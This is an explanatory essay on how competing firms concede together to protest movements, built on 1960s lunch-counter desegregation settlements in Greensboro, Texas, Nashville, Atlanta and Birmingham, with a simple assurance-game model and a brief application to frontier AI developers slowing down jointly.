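# Collective settlements: how acting together lowers what it costs each firm to concede

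## Why would a firm that is willing to concede refuse to do it alone?

In a collective settlement, competing firms make the same concession to a protest movement together, usually on an agreed date. Merchants in the American South made such settlements in the early 1960s, when Black students and their supporters demanded an end to racial segregation in shops and restaurants. Many of those merchants held out for months first, and some said during that time that they would serve everyone if their competitors did too. The same reasoning applies to any firm facing a demand that its rivals can ignore, including the companies that now build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

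On February 1, 1960, four Black college freshmen sat down at the whites-only lunch counter of the F. W. Woolworth store in Greensboro, North Carolina. They were refused service and stayed until closing. Lunch counters were the fast-food restaurants of the period. The country had more than 30,000 of them, according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive's *Civil Rights Movement History 1960*, many in chains such as Woolworth, which had 2,130 stores. Black customers could shop elsewhere in these stores but could not sit at the counter to eat.

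The manager, Clarence "Curly" Harris, told the students that he could not serve them because the other stores would get his business, and a store he had spent thirty years building up would close. One of the four, Jibreel Khazan (then Ezell Blair Jr.), recalled this decades later, in an account that Byrne (2015), in *Curly Harris Papers*, reported for a student newspaper. Khazan may not have remembered the exact words, but they fit what Harris did that week. On the fourth day the protest reached the S. H. Kress store down the street. Harris offered to integrate if Kress and other stores did the same, and they refused, according to NCpedia's *The Greensboro Four*. He also seems to have called for a meeting at which the city's new human relations committee would put the question to all the downtown restaurant owners. According to his scrapbook, the owners answered, "They are sitting on your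 seats, not ours."

Refusing was expensive too. By the third day students held 63 of the counter's 65 seats. Over the year the store lost about $200,000 in sales ($2.1 million in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*), and Harris's own salary fell with the store's results. Sales fell by 20 percent and profits by 50 percent, according to Object of History's *Segregation is Wrong*. (NCpedia says sales fell by half, probably a mix-up of the two figures.) Harris estimated that Black customers made up only 5 percent of his trade, so their boycott alone could not have done this much damage. Most of the lost sales must have been to other customers, whom the demonstrations scared away. But he also expected to lose white customers if he integrated the counter.

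### Disruption cost and concession cost

The sociologist Joseph Luders gave names to the two losses Harris was weighing, first in a 2006 article in the *American Journal of Sociology* and then in his book *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change* (2010). Earlier research had mostly looked at the protesters, their tactics and their outside support. In the book's first chapter, "The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes," Luders asked instead why the targets of a movement give in.

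Disruption cost is what a firm loses through sit-ins, boycotts, bad publicity or other pressure while it refuses a demand. Concession cost is what it loses by meeting the demand. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, quote Luders's definition of concession cost as "actual or anticipated losses resulting from acceding to movement demands". The word "anticipated" matters because a manager has to decide before knowing what customers will do. In the case studies of Luders (2010), in *Local Struggles*, targets also based their estimates of both costs partly on what they expected bystanders and opponents to do or not do.

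The basic prediction is that a firm concedes when its disruption cost exceeds its concession cost. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, give the standard example of a concession cost in this setting: white customers who refuse to patronize a store that desegregates. Firms differ in how exposed they are to each cost, so the same sit-in can move one store and leave another where it was. Luders sorted the possible responses into four types:

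| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: opposes the movement firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The Greensboro stores in the spring of 1960 look like vacillators. They closed their counters "in the interest of public safety", let a mayor's committee negotiate for weeks without agreeing to anything, and closed the counters again when the sit-ins resumed in April. A movement can try to turn a vacillator into an accommodator by continuing to raise the disruption cost or by lowering the concession cost, which depends partly on what rival stores do.

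Turner and De Fazio argue that the framework leaves out ideology and emotion. They applied it to the government of Northern Ireland in 1968, which faced its own civil rights movement. Both of minister William Craig's costs were high, so the framework predicted that he would vacillate. Instead, he resisted throughout and lost his cabinet post for it. The objection also applies to the merchants, since some Southern store owners surely believed in segregation. Such an owner may keep refusing however many competitors give in. The argument for acting together concerns owners who would concede if it cost them less.

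It is hard to tell an owner who would concede if others did from one who would not concede at all, since either can safely say "I will if they will" while the others are refusing. Alston, in *Greensboro Sit-Ins at Woolworth's, February-July 1960*, judges that local business owners favored the status quo and did not genuinely work toward a compromise. Harris is believable mainly because Woolworth's did concede when his condition was met. Its regional officers gave in once Kress and Meyer's, a department store, had agreed to desegregate, according to Object of History's *How it Ended*. Accounts differ on when the regional office agreed. Alston dates its order to integrate to April, with the timing left to Harris, while NCpedia dates its approval to around June, on condition that other stores also began integrating. In both accounts, Harris waited until other stores would integrate too. His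 counter opened to Black customers on July 25, the same day as the one at Kress.

### What goes to rivals and what is lost anyway

If Harris had served the four students on the first afternoon and no other store had followed, some of his white customers would have gone down the street to Kress, which still had a whites-only counter. If Kress and the other stores had integrated at the same time as Harris, those customers would have had no segregated counter to go to, and most of them would probably have stayed.

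Other losses would have come regardless of what Kress did. A customer might stop eating downtown or close an account in anger, and a waitress might quit. Joint action does not reduce these losses, except perhaps by spreading the anger over more stores.

The split can be written down in a line or two. Let *D* be the disruption cost, *R* the part of the concession cost that goes to rivals, and *U* the part that the firm loses in any case. Alone, a firm concedes when *D* > *R* + *U*. If all its rivals concede at the same time, *R* drops out and the condition becomes *D* > *U*. A firm whose disruption cost lies above *U* but below *R* + *U* will therefore refuse alone and agree in company. To take invented figures, say a sit-in costs a store $200,000 a year, and the manager expects that conceding alone would cost $250,000, of which $180,000 would go to competitors. The manager refuses. In a joint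 concession the same manager expects to lose only $70,000, and accepts. (How much of *R* really disappears when only some rivals join is a harder question, which needs a fuller model.)

*R* includes blame for going first as well as lost sales. In Austin, Texas, Biggs and Andrews report, the managers of Woolworth and Kress would not desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they did not want to be singled out as "Yankee Merchants". Unlike lost sales, this blame does not benefit a rival. But it shrinks in the same way when every store desegregates, because a store is blamed for acting alone.

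Nobody seems to have measured the two parts separately, and the evidence consists of managers' recollections. In an oral history held by Kennesaw State University, a member of a family that ran a chain of lunch counters recalled that they wanted to integrate before anyone forced them to, but thought they had to wait for "someone else to go first". After a larger chain did, the family integrated and still lost charge accounts and "a lot of regulars". The speaker did not say where those regulars went. A wider settlement might have kept them if they moved to a competitor that was still segregated, but not if they simply stopped coming.

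The manager of the Woolworth in Corpus Christi, Texas, had the opposite experience. He opened his counter to Black customers in 1958 without consulting any other store. Morland (1960) interviewed him at length for *Lunch-Counter Desegregation in Corpus Christi, Galveston, and San Antonio, Texas*. He reported some "kicks" from other merchants and a few white customers, but noticed no loss of business. This is one man's impression, from an unusually easy city. The schools had integrated in 1955, about a third of the population was Latin American, and the organized white opposition was weak enough for civic leaders to laugh at. His experience therefore doesn't show that Harris could have done the same in Greensboro. Still, going alone did this manager little harm, and a manager who never tries it has no way of learning whether his fears were exaggerated.

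When the rivals told Harris that the students were on his seats and not theirs, they meant that their own disruption cost was close to zero. They might even have gained some customers from Woolworth. A store that is willing to concede can therefore be held back because its competitors are under no pressure, and the protesters have some control over that. Franklin McCain, another of the original four, said in a 1979 interview, Civil Rights Greensboro's *Jibreel Khazan and Franklin McCain*, that the students moved on to Kress because they had run out of room at Woolworth. They then decided that they should not single out two stores while everyone else got off "clean", and went on to a drugstore, a hotel, drive-ins and Meyer's.

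Time reported in February 1960 that the Congress of Racial Equality, a national civil rights group, gave the opposite advice, which was to concentrate on Woolworth's. In Luders's terms, concentrating the protest raises *D* at one firm but leaves its competitors free to take its customers if it concedes. Spreading the protest reduces the pressure on each firm but gives the competitors a reason to settle too. McCain's stated reason for spreading it was fairness, not economics, but the effect on the other stores would have been the same.

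Stores could also act together to keep refusing. In San Antonio, before any sit-ins there, the managers of the downtown stores met and informally agreed not to serve Black customers who demanded service. A few weeks later, most of the same managers agreed to desegregate together. One of them, from a national chain, had told the others that business was down 45 to 60 percent at some of the chain's stores where demonstrations had occurred.

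### "Local custom"

The head offices of the big chains said publicly that the decision was not theirs. At the April 1960 annual meeting of W. T. Grant, a Woolworth competitor, President Louis C. Lustenberger said that local custom governed the lunch counters: "Those are customs we can't change." Stories of Struggle's *Sit-Ins And Boycotts* reports that Woolworth's president, Robert C. Kirkwood, took the same position in May, promising to keep to "local customs, established by local people for the conduct of business in their community". Students were picketing the company's store in Watertown, New York, and Time reported that a Florida student just out of jail was among the first to speak at the tense meeting inside. Store managers also cited local custom. The High Point Enterprise's *Stools Replaced At Fayetteville Lunch Counters* reported that the Woolworth manager in Fayetteville, North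 Carolina, saw no value in meeting the protesters and said his counter would continue to follow local custom.

Whether the stores had a legal choice depended on the place. The Civil Rights Movement Archive says the law required segregation in most Southern communities, while Biggs and Andrews say that segregation at lunch counters rested more on custom than on ordinances. North Carolina's attorney general said no law prohibited a business from serving both races or required it to. Woolworth's served everyone at its Northern counters because that was the practice in Northern towns.

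Following local custom was a weak moral defense, and a circular one, because in a town where Woolworth, Kress and Grant ran many of the lunch counters, their own practice was a large part of the custom. It makes more sense as a description of their commercial position. A chain that does what the other stores in town do doesn't lose customers for having a different policy. The chains treated desegregation as one decision for the whole town, which they would join but not start. The policy did not bind every manager, however. The manager in Corpus Christi told Morland that Woolworth let its managers run their stores as they saw fit.

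Meanwhile the chains were taking losses in many towns at once. According to *Time*, Black customers accounted for at least a quarter of the business in Woolworth's 300 Southern branches, far above Harris's estimate for Greensboro, and sympathizers were picketing stores in the North. *Stores Abolish Segregation* (The Press, 1960) reported that in October 1960 four of the leading chains announced they had ended segregation at their lunch counters in 112 Southern cities, after talks with government, local authorities and other groups.

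### Commitments that depend on others

Harris's offer in the first week of the sit-ins was a conditional commitment, a promise to act if, and only if, others specified by name or description do the same. When enough of the others accept and they all move together, the result is a collective settlement. A firm that stays outside while its rivals join is a holdout. Kress would have been a holdout if it had kept its counter segregated after Woolworth and Meyer's integrated, and it could have gained the customers who left them. A firm defects if it breaks the commitment after joining, openly or in secret. For example, a store might serve everyone on the agreed day, then a week later begin telling Black customers that the counter was closed. Either way, the firms that kept their word would face some of the loss of business to rivals that the settlement was meant to prevent.

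Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Campaigners press them to slow down, or to adopt safeguards that take time and money. A developer that did so alone could expect to lose some customers, investors and researchers to a competitor, much as Harris expected to lose customers to Kress, and the competitor might well go on to build the model the first company had held back. If all the developers slowed down together, these losses to competitors would shrink, but others, such as lost income from delayed products, would remain. Unlike Harris, who could see from the sidewalk whether Kress was serving Black customers, an AI company cannot easily see what its rivals are training.

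## How did Southern merchants arrange to desegregate together?

Well before the Greensboro sit-ins, department stores in Kansas City, Missouri, could act together through the Kansas City Merchants' Association, which they first used to refuse desegregation. In September 1958, a club of Black professional women, the Twin Citians, formed a committee to open the stores' dining rooms to Black customers. The committee went to the stores one at a time, and each gave much the same excuse, that it was following the association's policy. O'Neill (2010), in *African Americans campaign for desegregation of department store eating facilities*, describes the association and the store managers as shifting responsibility to each other, even after the mayor stepped in.

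The campaigners picketed five stores from December 19, during the Christmas rush, and suspended the pickets in February so that talks could go on. When they said they would march through downtown if the talks failed, the association asked to meet them. On February 27, 1959, the managers of Macy's, Kline's and Peck's announced to a large gathering of campaigners that they would desegregate their dining areas right after an orientation program for Black customers. Women from the campaign ran these "diner tutorials" and drew up a schedule so that Black diners would not all come at once. Although a single association set policy for the trade, the Jones Store and Emery, Bird, Thayer waited another two months, saw that nothing had gone wrong at the first three, and desegregated too.

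### Three Texas cities, spring 1960

In May 1960, within weeks of the settlements in San Antonio, Corpus Christi and Galveston, the sociologist Kenneth Morland wrote a report on them for the Southern Regional Council, an interracial research group. He talked to managers, mediators, waitresses and taxi drivers, and attached the Galveston managers' written terms.

In San Antonio the mayor and other officials thought it best to stay out and urged the clergy to lead. The director of the local Council of Churches assembled Protestant, Catholic and Jewish representatives. Meanwhile the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) held a rally of 1,500 people on March 13 and decided to send the downtown stores an ultimatum that would expire that Thursday. The clergy persuaded the store managers to meet that Tuesday by promising that the merchants would make the decision themselves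 and that nobody would publicize the meeting. The meeting lasted all day. According to Morland, the manager whose chain had lost so much business elsewhere changed the direction of the discussion. He cited the sales figures and pointed out that white customers in his store already tried on hats and girdles that Black customers had tried on, so it was silly to call a shared lunch counter too personal.

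Almost all the managers agreed to open their counters the next day, Wednesday, March 16. (Morland's narrative gives the date as March 20, but his introduction and the days of the week fit March 16.) The San Antonio Conservation Society's *The People Behind San Antonio's Remarkable Lunch Counter Integration* counts seven downtown stores, including Woolworth's. Joske's, a large department store, asked for more time.

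The managers wanted three things in return. First, they wanted Black leaders to ask their community to move slowly at first. Second, they wanted those leaders to take no action for 30 days against any store that was not ready. Third, they wanted the clergy to win over white churchgoers, which addressed the managers' fear of losing white customers. The clergy began at once, and a letter asked ministers to commend the merchants from the pulpit that Sunday and to urge "continued patronage".

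Reporters and cameramen came on the first day anyway. When two Black men entered the Kress cafeteria, the white patrons were more interested in the newsmen than in the men. One woman asked what the excitement was about and, when told, said she thought Black customers had always eaten there. The managers reported a few complaints by telephone and a few closed accounts, but no loss of sales.

Corpus Christi's managers settled without a committee. The Kress manager had been letting a Black employee eat at one end of the counter, but in mid-March he refused to serve the employee's invited friend. A local NAACP leader telephoned to arrange a talk. Before they met, the manager called together the managers of Walgreen's, Grant's and Lichtenstein's, a fashionable department store with a tea room. Woolworth's had served everyone since 1958, so these four stores were most of the remaining competition.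 After several conferences they agreed on March 25 to desegregate, and the last of the downtown counters did so on March 28. The managers asked that there be no formal publicity. Black ministers told their congregations, and the news spread by word of mouth, so quietly that when Morland asked the pastor of a leading white church, the pastor did not know whether any lunch counters in the city had desegregated.

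Galveston is the most useful of the three cases, partly because Morland thought it most resembled the rest of the South and partly because of the written terms. On March 11, 25 students from the Black high school sat down at Woolworth's. The manager turned off the lights and the burners, so the students went on to Walgreen's, McCrory's and Kress. After a few days, the Woolworth's manager asked their 16-year-old leader to find some adults the managers could talk to. The student went to a Black real estate dealer, T. D. Armstrong, who suggested a white lawyer. The lawyer decided against seeing the managers alone and formed a committee of eleven prominent white residents, including four ministers, three lawyers and the owner of a radio and television station.

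At the committee's meeting with the managers, one of them said he was willing to desegregate his lunch counters if the others would. He had grown up in East Texas and lived in Galveston longer than the other managers, who felt that he knew the town. Committee members told Morland that his statement was the turning point. Curly Harris had made essentially the same offer in Greensboro the month before, but to stores that had little reason to agree. The other Galveston managers were in the same room and had sit-ins at their own counters too.

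The written terms, dated March 30, named nine businesses: Woolworth's, Walgreen's, Kress, McCrory's, Neisner's, and the Star, Central, Pharr and Texas drugstores. They set the opening for Tuesday, April 5, because it was meant to fall on the day with the fewest customers. Two more drugstores, Romar and Seawall, were not ready. The Black committee promised not to hold sit-ins there or boycott them for a month, and to speak to the managers before doing anything after that.

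There was to be no publicity until the opening was "an accomplished fact". If reporters called, the managers would say they had acted in the interest of the whole community. Nobody was to suggest they had done it "to avoid violence", since that might attract extremists. The police commissioner would supply extra officers.

The terms also required a good deal of the Black residents. High school students had started the protest, but they were the last allowed to use the counters, after a two-week wait. Even then, they were not to sit next to a white customer if another seat was free. Adult leaders were to present the new service as a "privilege" granted by the stores, not a legal right. The Black community accepted all of these conditions, and Morland reports that it kept every one.

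On April 5 the *Galveston Tribune* ran the headline "City Lunch Counters Integrated", the first official news of the decision. Few Black customers came in the opening days, and no more than two sat together. White customers closed four accounts at one drugstore and two at another. One of these was closed by a husband over the telephone, and his wife came in the next day to reopen it and apologize. At a drugstore with 40 counter seats, counter sales for April 1–19 were about the same as the year before, and sales in the rest of the store were several hundred dollars higher.

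One manager told Morland that if the stores had tried to desegregate without the sit-ins, the white community would have been up in arms. He seems to have thought the crisis made the decision defensible to his white customers, which an agreement among merchants alone would not have done. Another manager said of the episode, "Most of our fears were creations of our own minds."

### Nashville and Greensboro

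In Nashville, Tennessee, merchants and protesters negotiated directly once mediation had failed. After the sit-ins began in February 1960, the mayor appointed a committee of Black and white members, which proposed dividing the lunch counters into separate sections. The students and their supporters rejected that. Diane Nash, one of the student leaders, went to see Greenfield Pitts, vice-president of a leading department store. "I approached the merchants and she approached her group," Pitts said in an interview for *The Sit-In Story*, a documentary record (Randall, 1961). About four meetings followed. Pitts thought the two sides did not need an outsider because each knew what it wanted and how far it could go.

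BlackPast's *Nashville Sit-Ins (1960)* describes weeks of secret talks that ended in an agreement in the first week of May. On the afternoon of May 10, Black customers came to six downtown stores in groups of two or three, and the staff served them without incident. Harvey's and Cain-Sloan led the six, according to the Historical Marker Database. The protesters had targeted about ten stores, according to Clio's *Nashville Sit-Ins Challenge Segregation, 1960*, so several did not take part. Fred Harvey, president of Harvey's, later said that customers closed only 13 of the store's 60,000 charge accounts. He told Tanner (1963, *Integration Impact*, *Wall Street Journal*) that the "so-what" attitude of white customers was the greatest surprise he ever had.

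Nashville was the first major Southern city "outside of Texas" to begin desegregating its lunch counters, according to the Historical Marker Project's *Desegregating Nashville's Lunch Counters*. People often drop those qualifications and call it the first Southern city to desegregate them. It was only a beginning, since demonstrations continued there until the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as the Civil Rights Movement Archive's *The Sit-Ins of 1960* notes.

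Greensboro took longer than any of these cities. Ed Zane, a city councilman, chaired the mayor's committee there and met with both the students and the merchants. A catalog summary of Zane (1975), *Oral History Interview with Edward Zane by William Chafe*, lists among his topics the resistance of business leaders and the reluctance of the mayor and council to get involved. Harris opened his counter in July, and Alston thinks the opening of the Woolworth counter in nearby Winston-Salem hurried him.

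Woolworth's arranged for its own employees to be the first Black customers served at its Greensboro lunch counter. Geneva Tisdale, who worked behind the counter, described the plan in a 1998 interview that Object of History reproduces. Her supervisor told her and two other Black employees to bring dress clothes to work on July 25. At a signal, they were to change upstairs, walk around the store as if shopping, and sit at three separate places along the counter, where chosen waitresses would serve them. They were to order something they could eat quickly and be back in uniform before the photographers came. When the cameramen arrived, the three women were standing behind the counter, and the cameramen never learned that they had been the first customers.

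Most of the student protesters had gone home for the summer. By the time they returned, Alston writes, equal service at the lunch counters was no longer a novelty. But the owners of Greensboro's restaurants, motels and movie theaters had treated the protests as a problem for variety stores. Their businesses stayed segregated, and a second round of protests began there in 1963.

### Atlanta and Dallas, 1961

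Atlanta's merchants agreed in March 1961 to desegregate their lunch counters that September. Students had sat in at eight downtown stores the previous October. A thirty-day truce ended without a settlement, and renewed protests closed every downtown lunch counter by the end of November, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Atlanta Sit-Ins*. Sales at the end of the year were 13 percent lower than the year before. Older Black leaders then negotiated a settlement privately with white business leaders. The main negotiators included A. T. Walden, a retired Black lawyer, and Ivan Allen Jr., president of the Chamber of Commerce.

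The protests would stop at once, and the stores would integrate their counters after the city's schools desegregated that fall under a court order, according to *Atlanta University Center District*, a National Park Service history. A clipping in the Committee on the Appeal for Human Rights' *COAHR News Articles, Store Facilities Reopen, circa 1960* describes this as an "if" clause: if the schools did not desegregate in the fall, the lunch counters would not do so then either. Unlike Harris's condition, this one depended on a court order that no merchant had asked for or could be blamed for. It also gave every store the same date, so none had to go first. But Black customers had to wait another half a year, with a risk that trouble at the schools would delay integration further.

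Each side also acknowledged in their joint statement that it could not commit any group other than the one it represented, according to a news report held by the Bentley Historical Library. This limit mattered especially on the protesters' side, because the students had not made the deal. The Civil Rights Digital Library's *Sit-Ins Atlanta GA* recounts that they objected to it on campus before giving in.

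The schools and the counters did desegregate. The Atlanta History Center's *The Atlanta Student Movement* records that in September four young Black women ate in the Magnolia Room, the elegant restaurant at Rich's department store. The Civil Rights Movement Archive reports only that "many" owners had opened their counters by then. In 1963 student leaders still told the new mayor that the city had not met the goals they set in 1960.

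The Dallas Citizens Council, an organization of local business leaders, took the initiative in Dallas. According to The Bagpipe, a high school newspaper, its members had little interest in racial justice, but they saw that segregation was becoming bad for business and worried that outside companies might boycott the city. Council members joined Black leaders, including A. Maceo Smith and the attorney William J. Durham, in a Committee of 14. In 1961 the committee persuaded almost 50 downtown restaurants to desegregate. The council also sponsored a film, *Dallas at the Crossroads*, which urged white residents to be civil when federally enforced desegregation came.

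The group of almost 50 restaurants was large, but it did not include every restaurant downtown. In late May 1964, the downtown Piccadilly Cafeteria refused to serve Clarence Broadnax, a Black customer, and police arrested him twice in one day, according to UNT Libraries (2018). Weeks of protest ended with another conditional promise, this time to serve Black customers as soon as President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act. The cafeteria began serving them two and a half hours after he signed, The Sixth Floor Museum reports, and by then the law required its competitors to do the same.

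### Birmingham, 1963

In Birmingham, Alabama, the merchants wanted the banks to join them. Richard Pizitz, whose family owned one of the big department stores, asked a leading banker to hire Black tellers on the same day that the stores hired Black salespeople. In *1963 retail boycott leveraged change in Birmingham, Alabama* (Kelly, 2023), Pizitz recalled the banker's answer, "Richard, this is a retailer problem. It's not our problem." A bank was unlikely to take the store's customers, so Pizitz must mainly have wanted someone to share the blame. The stores went ahead without the banks. Under their settlement with the protesters, announced on May 10, 1963, the stores would desegregate fitting rooms within three days of the end of demonstrations. They would remove the signs on restrooms and drinking fountains within 30 days after a court had settled who governed the city, and start desegregating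 lunch counters within 60. Pizitz said white customers then closed thousands of charge accounts, a much worse reaction than merchants had faced in Nashville or Galveston.

### Who could bring the stores together

In San Antonio and Galveston, go-betweens not only carried messages but also brought together managers who had been deciding separately, so that each could hear what the others would do. John Cunningham, a retired college president, chaired the mayor's committee that settled the sit-ins in Charlotte, North Carolina. He told Randall that white people there had known their own feelings but "have been afraid of the public". The managers were probably in a similar position, since each could know whether he was willing to desegregate but could only guess about the others.

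Both sides had to trust the person who brought them together. The Galveston lawyer had chaired a committee that recommended desegregating the schools, which is presumably why Armstrong thought of him. As a prominent white citizen, he could also get the managers to come. His committee included a clothing merchant and a furniture store owner, who could speak to the managers as fellow businessmen. In San Antonio the clergy could offer the managers public support that the protesters could not.

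None of this guaranteed success, as Zane found in Greensboro, and it was not always necessary. The Kress manager in Corpus Christi and Pitts in Nashville arranged for merchants to desegregate together from inside the trade. Pitts saw no need for a third party in the negotiations, but he regretted that Nashville had no white leaders willing to prepare the public, and he thought the city went through a period of violence as a result.

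In Baltimore, a go-between helped choose which stores students picketed. Students were picketing a suburban branch of the Hecht-May department store, which told a court that it had lost a third of its retail trade. The local secretary of the Urban League, a civil rights organization with good business contacts, advised them to demonstrate at all four of the big downtown department stores. The students did not know that he had first discussed the idea with Hecht-May's executives, or that the company wanted its competitors picketed too. August Meier, a historian who took part in the protests, learned this afterwards and reported it in *The Successful Sit-Ins in a Border City*.

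### Which stores, and on what day

The Baltimore stores never made a joint agreement, but they watched each other closely. When the students went downtown in late March 1960, Hochschild-Kohn served them at once. Its restaurant trade dropped temporarily, and it received many approving letters. Hecht-May and another store indicated that they would desegregate if Hutzler's, the city's leading department store, did. One executive, quoted by Meier, said they were hitching their wagon to Hutzler's star. In April the president of Hutzler's announced that it would desegregate, and the other two followed immediately.

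When merchants agreed on a list, it rarely went beyond the places that a shopper would regard as alternatives, such as the lunch counters of downtown variety stores and drugstores and the dining rooms of department stores. In Galveston, the terms required Black customers to answer "No" if a reporter asked whether cafes and restaurants would be next. The widest of these settlements was in Houston, where seventy downtown stores desegregated over one weekend in 1960, according to the University of Houston's *Civil Rights Campaigns (1955-1980, Section 7)*. Calling most of these settlements "citywide," including Houston's, overstates their reach, because a settlement among downtown stores could leave hotels, theaters and neighborhood restaurants segregated.

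The truces for stores that were not ready are a little puzzling. If a manager's main fear was that white customers would go to a segregated counter down the street, he should have wanted the pickets to concentrate on that counter. Yet in San Antonio and Galveston the managers who were about to open asked for their slower competitors to be left alone. Perhaps two drugstores out of eleven could not take much trade from the rest. Or perhaps the managers cared more about having downtown quiet, since demonstrations at any store could keep shoppers away from all of them. (The number of rivals that a settlement has to cover is a question for the model in the next section.)

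A shared date meant that no store had to be first, even by a day. How soon it came varied. San Antonio's managers gave opponents one night to organize. In Galveston, six days passed between the written terms and the opening, and managers used that time to talk to their employees. Some waitresses objected, but none resigned. Merchants could also tie a later date to something that was going to happen anyway, as in Atlanta. Fort Worth copied that approach in 1963, when a committee of Black and white members announced that the city's hotels, restaurants, theaters and department stores would all desegregate in September along with its schools, Tanner reported.

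### Keeping the first day quiet

In Houston, three go-betweens promised the seventy stores that there would be no bad publicity and arranged a media blackout to make sure of it. They were John T. Jones, who published the *Houston Chronicle*; Hobart Taylor, a Black businessman; and Bob Dundas, a vice-president of Foley's department store. Merchants elsewhere had to rely on asking the press to cooperate. In San Antonio and Galveston, the mediators talked reporters from national magazines out of photographing them. *Life* settled for a picture of four Galveston clergymen beside a "Welcome to Galveston" sign.

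An unplanned first meal could turn violent. During the Nashville protests, four students went to eat at the Greyhound bus station after hearing that it had begun serving Black customers. One of them, Peggy Alexander, told Randall that the staff served them politely enough. Then a reporter came in to take a picture, a waitress ran out screaming at him with a knife in her hand, and a crowd began to gather. As the students got up to leave, white youths knocked two of them down, and one lost half of his two front teeth. The station had already agreed to serve them, so the merchants had some reason to think that serving Black customers was safer without a photographer in the room.

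The arrangements depended heavily on the restraint of Black customers. They came in small numbers, dressed well and stayed away when asked, rules that white customers did not have to follow. A shoeshiner in San Antonio said he would eat at one of the newly opened counters only when he could be properly dressed, not in his work clothes with polish on his hands.

### Compliance that anyone could see

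Merchants and customers could check for themselves whether a store was keeping its word. A rival manager could walk down the street and look at the counter, and a Black customer could sit down and order. In San Antonio, five Black youths stood outside Woolworth's arguing about whether the staff would serve them. A member of the mediating committee who was nearby assured them that the staff would, and suggested that they not all sit together. Two went in and ate, and the other three took their turn after the first two came out.

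The managers could do this and still keep the change out of the newspapers, because they only needed to know about each other. But the customers who were meant to benefit were the most likely to miss the news. After the Corpus Christi Woolworth desegregated its lunch counter in 1958, some Black customers kept eating standing up for weeks, until a local dentist asked them why and checked with the manager.

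Partial desegregation was just as easy to spot. When its 30 days were up, Joske's in San Antonio opened its basement cafeteria to Black customers, arguing that only the basement was comparable to the other stores' lunch counters. It kept its more fashionable restaurants on the first and second floors closed to them, and picketers soon appeared outside.

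## When does acting together lower the cost for each firm?

The rule that a store concedes along with the others when *D* exceeds *U* compares only a street where every store has desegregated with one where none has. But a manager who hears of a settlement can also stay out of it and pick up the customers who leave the other stores. Whether the settlement holds depends on how profitable this is.

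### Six stores on one street

Take six competing stores, as an illustration with invented numbers. Each has sales of 100 before the protests begin.

- *D* = 20 is the disruption cost.
- *a* = 35 is what a store loses if it desegregates alone.
- *b* = 5 is what each store loses if all six desegregate.
- *m* is the share of a store's five rivals that are still segregated.
- *r* is the fraction of diverted trade that the segregated stores capture.

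So *b* is the loss a store takes whatever its rivals do (*U*), and *a* − *b* = 30 is the part that depends on rivals (*R*). Suppose this second part grows in proportion to *m*, the share of rivals still segregated. A store that desegregates then loses *b* + (*a* − *b*)*m*. If one rival in five is still segregated, the store loses 5 + 30 × 0.2 = 11, of which 6 is diverted trade.

A store that refuses loses *D* but gains *r*(*a* − *b*)(1 − *m*) from the rivals that have desegregated. With one holdout, the other five stores each lose 6 in diverted trade, or 30 in all. If *r* is 0.4, the holdout gains 12 of that. No store on the street gets the other 18, because some customers find the segregated counter full or eat at home.

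Conceding pays when a store loses less by conceding than by refusing:

*b* + (*a* − *b*)*m* < *D* − *r*(*a* − *b*)(1 − *m*)

Moving the captured trade to the other side gives the rule:

*D* > *b* + (*a* − *b*)[*m* + *r*(1 − *m*)]

The right side is the full concession cost, including the trade that a store gives up by not holding out. It comes to the following amounts:

| Rivals still segregated | *m* | Full cost if *r* = 0.4 | Full cost if *r* = 1 |
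|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.0 | 35 |
| One | 0.2 | 20.6 | 35 |
| Two | 0.4 | 24.2 | 35 |
| Three | 0.6 | 27.8 | 35 |
| Four | 0.8 | 31.4 | 35 |
| All five | 1 | 35.0 | 35 |

### When a shared date is enough

With *r* = 0.4, a disruption cost of 20 exceeds the full cost of desegregating only if every rival also desegregates. A store then loses 5 if it joins them and 8 if it stays out (20 to the protests, less the 12 it captures). If even one rival stays segregated, the full cost rises to 20.6 and refusing is slightly better. Each store therefore prefers to desegregate if all the others do, and otherwise to wait.

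Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two equilibria, meaning situations in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. Either all six stores refuse and each loses 20, or all six desegregate and each loses 5. Setting a shared date can move the stores from the worse equilibrium to the better one, where no store gains by going back on its own.

How many rivals a settlement has to cover depends on the pressure. At *D* = 20 it has to cover all of them, but at 21 the stores could tolerate one holdout among a store's five rivals, and at 25 they could tolerate two. (The two drugstores that stayed out in Galveston were a fifth of the ten rivals that each of the other nine stores had, so *m* was 0.2 there too.)

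The better equilibrium also depends on the protesters being able to come back. If the movement disbanded once the counters were integrated, *D* would fall to zero, and a store could gain 12 by segregating again while its rivals stayed integrated. That temptation may weaken over time, because white customers who have got used to integrated counters have less reason to switch to a segregated one.

### When a shared date is not enough

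Now suppose *r* = 1, so that segregated stores capture every sale that desegregated stores lose to diversion. The full cost of desegregating is then 35, however many rivals desegregate. When more of them do, a store loses less by joining them, but it also gives up a larger gain from staying segregated, and the two effects cancel.

If all five rivals open their counters, a store that joins them loses 5. A store that stays segregated captures 30, loses 20 to the protests, and ends up 10 ahead. If no rival opens, a store loses 20 by refusing and 35 by conceding. Refusing is better by 15 in both cases, so all six stores refuse and lose 20 each, when they could have lost 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by refusing whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if all cooperated. Even if the managers agreed on a date to open, each would still want to break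 the agreement.

With these numbers the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *r* exceeds 0.5, which is (*D* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). Nobody seems to have measured *r* in any Southern city, but there are two reasons to think it was well below 1. A counter with 40 seats could not serve the lunch customers of five other stores, and no rival gained from the part of *R* that was blame for going first. The value of *a* is just as uncertain. If managers overestimated it, as the Corpus Christi manager's experience suggests they may have, they would have refused even where conceding was the better choice.

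### Hockey helmets

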